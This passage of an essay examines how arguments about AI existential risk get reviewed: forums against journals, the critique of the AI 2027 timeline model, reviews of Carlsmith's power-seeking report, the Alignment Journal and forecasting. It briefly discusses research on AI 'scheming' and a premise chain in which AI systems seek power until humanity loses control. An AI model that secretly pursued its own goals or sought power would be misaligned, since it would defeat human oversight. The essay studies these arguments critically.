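Price criticizes a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering, published two years before the journal invited companies to submit their models. He argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to rule out the danger with the confidence that the stakes required, especially when leading researchers in the field were worried. He does not claim that the editors were wrong about the danger itself.

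To gauge how high that confidence should be, Price looks to commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident for every ten million flights. He suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatened the whole species. On the scale used above, a one in ten million chance of losing 1,000 units justifies spending only a ten-thousandth of a unit. A risk just above Price's limit therefore deserves someone's attention and perhaps a research grant, but nothing like a ban. Price's argument is about what officials may ignore, so Cohen could accept it and still hold his own view of what they should rely on.

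One objection is that a low bar lets in any frightening speculation. In the extreme version, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so enormous that even a minute chance he is telling the truth seems to justify handing it over. Price replies that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

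This is a better answer to the mugger than to the official. The official does not have to pay everyone who tells a terrible story, but she needs to distinguish a 1% risk from a one in a million risk, and the figures Price has in mind are mostly expert opinions rather than measurements. The lower the bar, the more an error matters. If she believes a risk is 0.1% when it is really 0.001%, she will pay a hundred times too much to avoid it. A referee who makes an author define the disaster and write out each step towards it can at least remove stories that stop making sense once stated clearly.

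Price's principle can also apply to the precautions. Controls strict enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI might give one government powers that nobody could later take away, and a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe too. An official who follows Price has to take both dangers seriously, and to choose between them she needs some estimate of how likely each is.

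## Other ways to scrutinise an argument

People who work on AI risk rely mostly on post-publication review, which is public criticism of a work after it appears, for example in forum comments. Some organisations also commission reviews of their own reports. In 2026 a group of researchers opened the Alignment Journal, for work on how to make advanced AI act in line with human values.

| | Machine learning conference | Forum | Commissioned review | Alignment Journal |
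|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' expertise | Researchers in the field | Anyone, from specialists to beginners | Experts whom the organisation picks | Specialists whom editors pick, some of them volunteers |
| Independence | Conference assigns the referees | Commenters often share the author's outlook | Author's side chooses and often pays | Editors choose, but most of the money comes from AI safety funders |
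| Anonymity | Authors and referees | Optional pseudonyms | Author usually knows the reviewers | Reviewers until acceptance, authors never |
| Power to refuse | Yes | No | In practice, no | Yes |
| Speed | 20 weeks at NeurIPS | Hours to months | Varies | Four weeks planned for a first report |
| Visibility to outsiders | The verdict, sometimes the reviews | Everything, scattered through the comments | The reviews, if the organisation publishes them | A summary with each accepted paper |

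### Wei Dai's case for forums

On LessWrong in 2017, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also works on decision theory, made the case for forums. Defenders of peer review had said it protects researchers from cranks and from ideas that have already been refuted. Dai replied that forum users can easily spot both. He judges articles in his own specialty directly, and for the rest he uses the votes and comments to decide whether to read further.

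He saw two advantages over refereeing. Every specialist can see all the work in the field, so only one of them has to notice that an idea is promising and tell the others. Comments are also public, so careless ones damage the commenter's reputation, a risk that anonymous referees don't face.

The first advantage matters most for good work that nearly everyone would overlook. Suppose each specialist has a 10% chance of seeing the merit in an unusual paper. The chance that at least one of three referees sees it is 27%, but with thirty forum readers it is 96%. However, having thirty readers also gives an attractive bad argument more chances to find a supporter. If each reader has a 5% chance of being persuaded by it, there is a 79% chance that at least one will recommend it. Forums will therefore probably reject sound work less often than journals do, but they will let more unsound work through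 unless critics are as active as enthusiasts.

Some people who answered Dai disagreed. One said that filtering out cranks took so much effort that academics had given up on it. Another said that two anonymous referees had found important flaws in an article they had submitted and later published. This person doubted that readers of an ordinary post would have made the effort, because referees have to write pages of comments and forum readers can move on. A third admitted that it was very discouraging to post an idea and get no response. Silence is also a problem for outsiders, who can't tell whether a post without criticism is sound or no competent person has read it.

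Dai wanted forums to be one of several institutions with different bad incentives, so that they would not all share the same blind spots. When someone suggested that a funder could award grants on the basis of online discussions, he answered that the discussions probably work well partly because no money depends on them. His preference for several institutions is easier to defend than his claim that forums are an obvious improvement on refereeing.

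### Thorstad's six points

In June 2023 the philosopher David Thorstad argued nearly the opposite, though not in direct reply to Dai. He criticised effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI. He compared its publishing habits with those of journals on six points.

Its members mostly publish on blogs, podcasts and forums, which have no scholarly reputation and often exist to promote a single cause. Readers comment only after publication, too late to keep bad work out or improve it before others see it. Anyone can comment, and few commenters have spent years studying the subject. Reviewers are seldom anonymous, so they have reason to go easy on authors and on the organisations that fund them. They can't reject a piece or insist on changes, and they usually review it after someone has decided to publish it. Thorstad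 adds that most scholars therefore don't read this work.

The points about timing, rejection and prior decisions all depend on whether reviewers can stop publication. Reviewers' power to reject a paper makes authors reply to criticism, but it filters less than Thorstad suggests, since a rejected author can submit elsewhere.

Thorstad and Dai disagree about anonymity. Dai thinks people are more careful when they sign their comments, while Thorstad thinks they are more timid. Each is probably right about some people. An established researcher who writes something foolish has a reputation to lose, whereas a student hoping for a grant has more to fear from offending the funder.

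Thorstad's point about expertise is true of the average commenter, but an author needs only one good critic. A researcher who commented on his post compared the referees' reports on one of their own papers with the LessWrong comments on it. Neither set was better in every way, but the criticism that turned out to be strongest, that growth was faster than exponential, appeared only on LessWrong and Twitter. The researcher chose this example, so it shows only that forums sometimes catch what referees miss.

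### The AI 2027 timeline model

The best-documented test of forum review concerns *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills nearly everyone. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. The group also published research supplements, including a computer model of when AI would write code better, faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers. The group said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text before publication, though some of them saw only parts of it.

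A computational physicist who writes as "titotal" read the model's code and posted a long critique that June. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, concentrates on how the model extends METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete. It began with tasks of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In about 40% of the simulations, each doubling then took 10% less time than the one before: 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65, and so on. Those times have a finite sum:

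time for infinitely many doublings = first doubling time ÷ share by which each one shrinks = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

With these central values, the curve reaches infinity in under four years wherever it starts. An AI that could do only a nanosecond of work in 2025 could do a trillion-year task by the same date. When a Reddit user cut the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for superhuman coders was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

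A curve like this can be a reasonable approximation over a short period, as titotal accepts, but then it needs evidence. One of the forecasters' reasons for it was that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. But this counts against the curve, because if older models were held longer before release, progress between models was slower than the release dates suggest. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to remove the argument.

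Other faults were visible only in the code. The forecasters' preferred method appeared to start from a curve fitted to benchmark scores, but the simulation ignored that curve and used dates the forecasters had estimated themselves. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI had sped up AI research by about 66% since 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated the gain at 3% to 30%. A graph that members of the group had shared as their prediction did not come from the model. Titotal also made a mistake, accusing the group of leaving a number out of its write-up. The number was in a table, and titotal apologised.

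### What the forecasters changed

Lifland and his colleagues first replied that the criticism would not move their overall median significantly, then edited the reply to say that it might. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* gave their full answer about six months after the critique. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After they fixed the faults the two critics had found, and a few they had found themselves, the median date for superhuman coders on Lifland's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of having them by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The direct fixes for titotal's points accounted for nine months of the delay.

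They kept the disputed curve and now think they should have given it more weight, because an AI much more capable than people should succeed at tasks of any length, and only a curve of roughly this kind allows for that. titotal considers an infinite time horizon unreasonable. The exchange corrected the bugs but did not narrow the disagreement over the assumption that most affected the result.

In an interview about the forecast on the podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026), Lifland said that titotal had made some good points but was too dismissive of this sort of forecasting. By then his median for fully automated coding was 2032, though he thought recent progress might bring it forward. METR has since reported a doubling time even shorter than the criticised model's initial 4.5 months. A referee who had rejected the model would still have been right about it, because a bad model can give a good answer.

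### What a referee might have done

A referee would probably have asked for the equation behind the curve, since the write-up contained almost none, and for a reason why each doubling should take 10% less time. A referee could make both requests from the text alone. Finding the unused benchmark curve meant reading the code, which conference referees don't have to do. Even people who do read code can miss a lot. The blogger who wrote *The practical value of flawed models* had already experimented with the simulation and distrusted the curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but had missed many of the other problems.

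The economist Tyler Cowen thought the critique showed that the group should have submitted its work to a journal. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He thinks the way to get criticism this thorough is to post the wrong answer online, at length, and listen to the replies. The critique appeared about two months after the forecast, when NeurIPS would still have been reviewing the forecast. But the forecast had already reached its huge audience, and probably few of those readers worked through a long article about its code. A journal could have made the group fix the model before anyone relied on it.

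Public correction also depends on the author's goodwill. The AI Futures Project had offered to pay critics. But by Thorstad's account, when forum critics wrote that all the public research by the AI safety company Conjecture together would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, the company called their post a "hit piece" and refused to engage with it in detail.

### Insularity and the ape-language comparison

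Forum critics tend to already find the subject worthwhile. One exception is titotal, who compares their difference from the forecasters to that between a physicist and a "Rationalist", a member of the community around LessWrong. If nearly everyone in a discussion accepts that AI systems will have long-term goals, even thirty readers can miss the same weak step in an argument.

In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own, with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers who badly wanted apes to talk reported striking anecdotes and read human meanings into them. Herbert Terrace, who had set out to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied the recordings and concluded that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers. Summerfield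 and colleagues thought that work on scheming similarly relied on anecdotes and human-like descriptions, and that it had too few controls and too little theory. They recommended clearer hypotheses and proper comparison conditions.

Peer review would not necessarily have prevented this. *Science* published one of the most famous early reports of a signing chimpanzee in 1969 and Terrace's criticism ten years later. The correction came from Terrace, who had done the experiment himself and was willing to doubt it. Such a critic is useful on a forum or in a journal, but neither can guarantee that one will appear.

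### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a long report on power-seeking AI for his employer, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. A summary, *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, explains that he broke the path to catastrophe into steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them. He estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and raised this to more than 10% a year later.

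The argument has six steps. It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI agents that plan, and people have strong incentives to build them. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. Some deployed systems then seek power in very damaging ways, their power-seeking grows until humanity has permanently lost power, and that loss is an existential catastrophe.

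Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review a draft, and Carlsmith posted twelve of the reviews, some with his replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* The reviewers included academic philosophers, such as Thorstad, and people who work on AI safety. Two of the reviewers, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, later worked together on *AI 2027*, which suggests that the field is small.

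The reviewers' estimates differ widely. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gave the six steps 55%, 80%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 80%, which multiply to 3.5%. Nate Soares put the total above 77%. Tarsney largely accepted Carlsmith's framing but was somewhat more hopeful about avoiding serious failures. Soares objected to the method itself because he thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right.

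Whether someone lists the conditions for catastrophe or for survival can matter more than any single estimate. Someone who thinks a catastrophe needs six things to happen, each with an 80% probability, will put the risk at 26%. Someone who thinks survival needs six things, each also at 80%, will put it at 74%. Carlsmith published the reviews of his report, so readers can see where the reviewers disagree and judge their reasons. A journal would have reduced the reviews to a single verdict, which might have depended on whether the editor had asked Tarsney or Soares.

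Thorstad's main complaint about such reviews is that they have no power to stop a report. He had never heard of Open Philanthropy scrapping one because of negative reviews. Reviewers also have reason to be kind, especially when the funder is paying them well, because they know that the funder will tell the author who they are and that most readers of a published review will be sympathetic to the author.

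The range of estimates suggests that this did not stop people from disagreeing with Carlsmith, and a funder that wanted only praise would probably not have asked Thorstad. Publicity may still have had a drawback. Two reviewers stayed anonymous, and an academic economist who reviewed the report declined, for reasons Carlsmith does not give, to let him publish the review in this format. The reviews are more useful for finding the argument's weak points than for helping an official judge whether it passed.

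### The Alignment Journal

A group of researchers has tried to combine the strengths of forums and journals. They announced the Alignment Journal in early 2026, in *An alignment journal*, and promised fast review by paid, named reviewers. They complain that conferences favour short-term gains in capability and rush their referees, that ordinary journals are slow and often lack expertise in the alignment literature, and that only the most popular work on forums gets deep expert attention.

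The organisers expected to pay most reviewers $500 to $2,000 for each paper. One possible scheme starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. Whoever writes the public summary gets $300 more. A reviewer who wrote an excellent review of a 20-page paper, submitted it two weeks early and wrote the summary would earn $1,500. Payment should attract busy experts, though the organisers admit that it may cause disputes over quality or look to other academics like a way of pocketing charitable money.

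The reviewer's summary, at first called a "reviewer abstract", appears beside the author's abstract and explains the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and who should read it. Authors who can't agree on the wording with the reviewers and editors may withdraw the paper. The organisers tried the idea at a conference in 2025, expecting disputes, but had very few. The summary is more helpful to officials than a bare acceptance, but they will see summaries only of papers the journal has accepted.

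Reviewers stay anonymous during the review, and the journal normally publishes their names if it accepts the paper. This is a compromise between Dai's and Thorstad's positions, since reviewers can speak freely at first but may have to defend a favourable verdict later. Reviewers know the author's identity throughout, because the journal requires a signed preprint. It exempts papers that the relevant archive refuses, which helps people whose position papers arXiv would turn away.

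The Alignment Journal requires that a paper's claims be correct, that the paper improve our principled understanding of intelligent systems, and that it be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The importance of a paper's main claim should not depend on any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The claim can be a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong", so a machine learning referee could not fault a paper simply for lacking experiments.

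The journal rejects benchmark papers, capability evaluations that make no theoretical advance, and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. For now, it is also unlikely to review work on AI governance, the social effects of AI or practical security. A careful paper on whether systems with long-term goals would seek power (premise 3) fits very well. A paper on whether such systems could defeat human defences (premise 4) would probably have to go elsewhere, as would most forecasts of when such systems will arrive. The journal could therefore provide better referees for the conceptual part of the risk case, but it is not set up to judge the whole case.

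Even within that scope, some arguments will be hard to place. In comments on *An alignment journal*, one reader asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy, which the reader thought essential to alignment but "especially hard for reviewers to judge". The organisers replied that they were still discussing this.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund provided most of the journal's first-year money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed, and the company NTT Research gave in-kind support. The journal's senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, and people from alignment organisations. Critics can fairly say that people who take the risk seriously are paying for reviews of arguments about it. The editors can reduce this worry by recruiting reviewers from outside the field, as they plan to do, and by publishing strong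 papers that argue against the case for AI risk. The journal says it wants more refutations and impossibility results.

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could now submit a paper. The journal's website then listed four manuscripts under review and no published papers. One surveys the weaknesses of proposed methods for controlling superintelligence, and another gives conditions under which an AI with slightly wrong values would produce a catastrophe. Only one of the four had more than one reviewer. It is too early to know whether money and better matching of reviewers to papers will produce better reviews.

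Philosophers will soon have another option. Weinberg (2026), in *New*, reports the launch of *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, an annual volume with a conference. Its executive editor, Seth Lazar, is also a senior editor of the Alignment Journal.

### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

A large survey of AI researchers can show that fear of extinction is not confined to a few people, but it can't show whether an argument is sound, because respondents don't have to give reasons. Forecasting tournaments give participants a track record, because organisers can score predictions once the outcome is known. Superforecasters are people whose predictions have been unusually accurate, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years.

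Superforecasters also assessed the premises in Carlsmith's report. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports that they put the overall risk at 1%, against Carlsmith's original 5%. They gave the step to humanity permanently losing power 5%, against his 40%. He moved only somewhat towards their estimates. Asked separately about a longer period, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together those answers imply a risk of at least 2.4%. This doesn't contradict their 1% estimate, because the dates and definitions differ, but anyone quoting either figure should also state the question the forecasters were asked.

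The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Reaching 2100 without such a catastrophe would favour the sceptics only slightly, by about 1.25 to 1, because they gave that outcome a 99.88% chance and the worried group gave it 80%. A good record on short-term questions is a reason to take someone's estimate seriously, but nobody yet has a record on this question.

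### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics a computer can now do much of what referees do. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the stated definitions and assumptions. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous open problem in optimization. The proof passed Lean, as Sophie Huiberts (2026) reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*, so nobody had to wait for a referee before trusting the reasoning. People still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the conjecture, but that is much less work than checking the whole proof.

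Someone could put the risk case into Lean in the same way. They might assume that developers will build highly capable systems with long-term goals, that such systems will seek power and that nobody will be able to stop them. From these assumptions they could prove that humanity will lose control. A sceptic could assume instead that people will always be able to stop such systems, and prove that humanity will keep control. Lean would accept both proofs, because it checks only whether a conclusion follows from the assumptions. It therefore could not settle the dispute about AI risk, which is almost entirely over the assumptions themselves.

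A computer could certify every line of Alexander Turner and colleagues' proof of their power-seeking theorem without showing that the theorem applies to real systems. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to theorems of this type, including Turner's.

Formal proof can expose some of the faults that referees ought to catch. The proof checker Lean rejects any step that depends on an unstated premise, so the author has to write the premise down. Someone combining two papers that use "goal" in different senses would have to define both kinds of goal and then prove, or openly assume, that a system with one kind will also have the other. Researchers would have to train and test real systems to find out whether that assumption is true of them.
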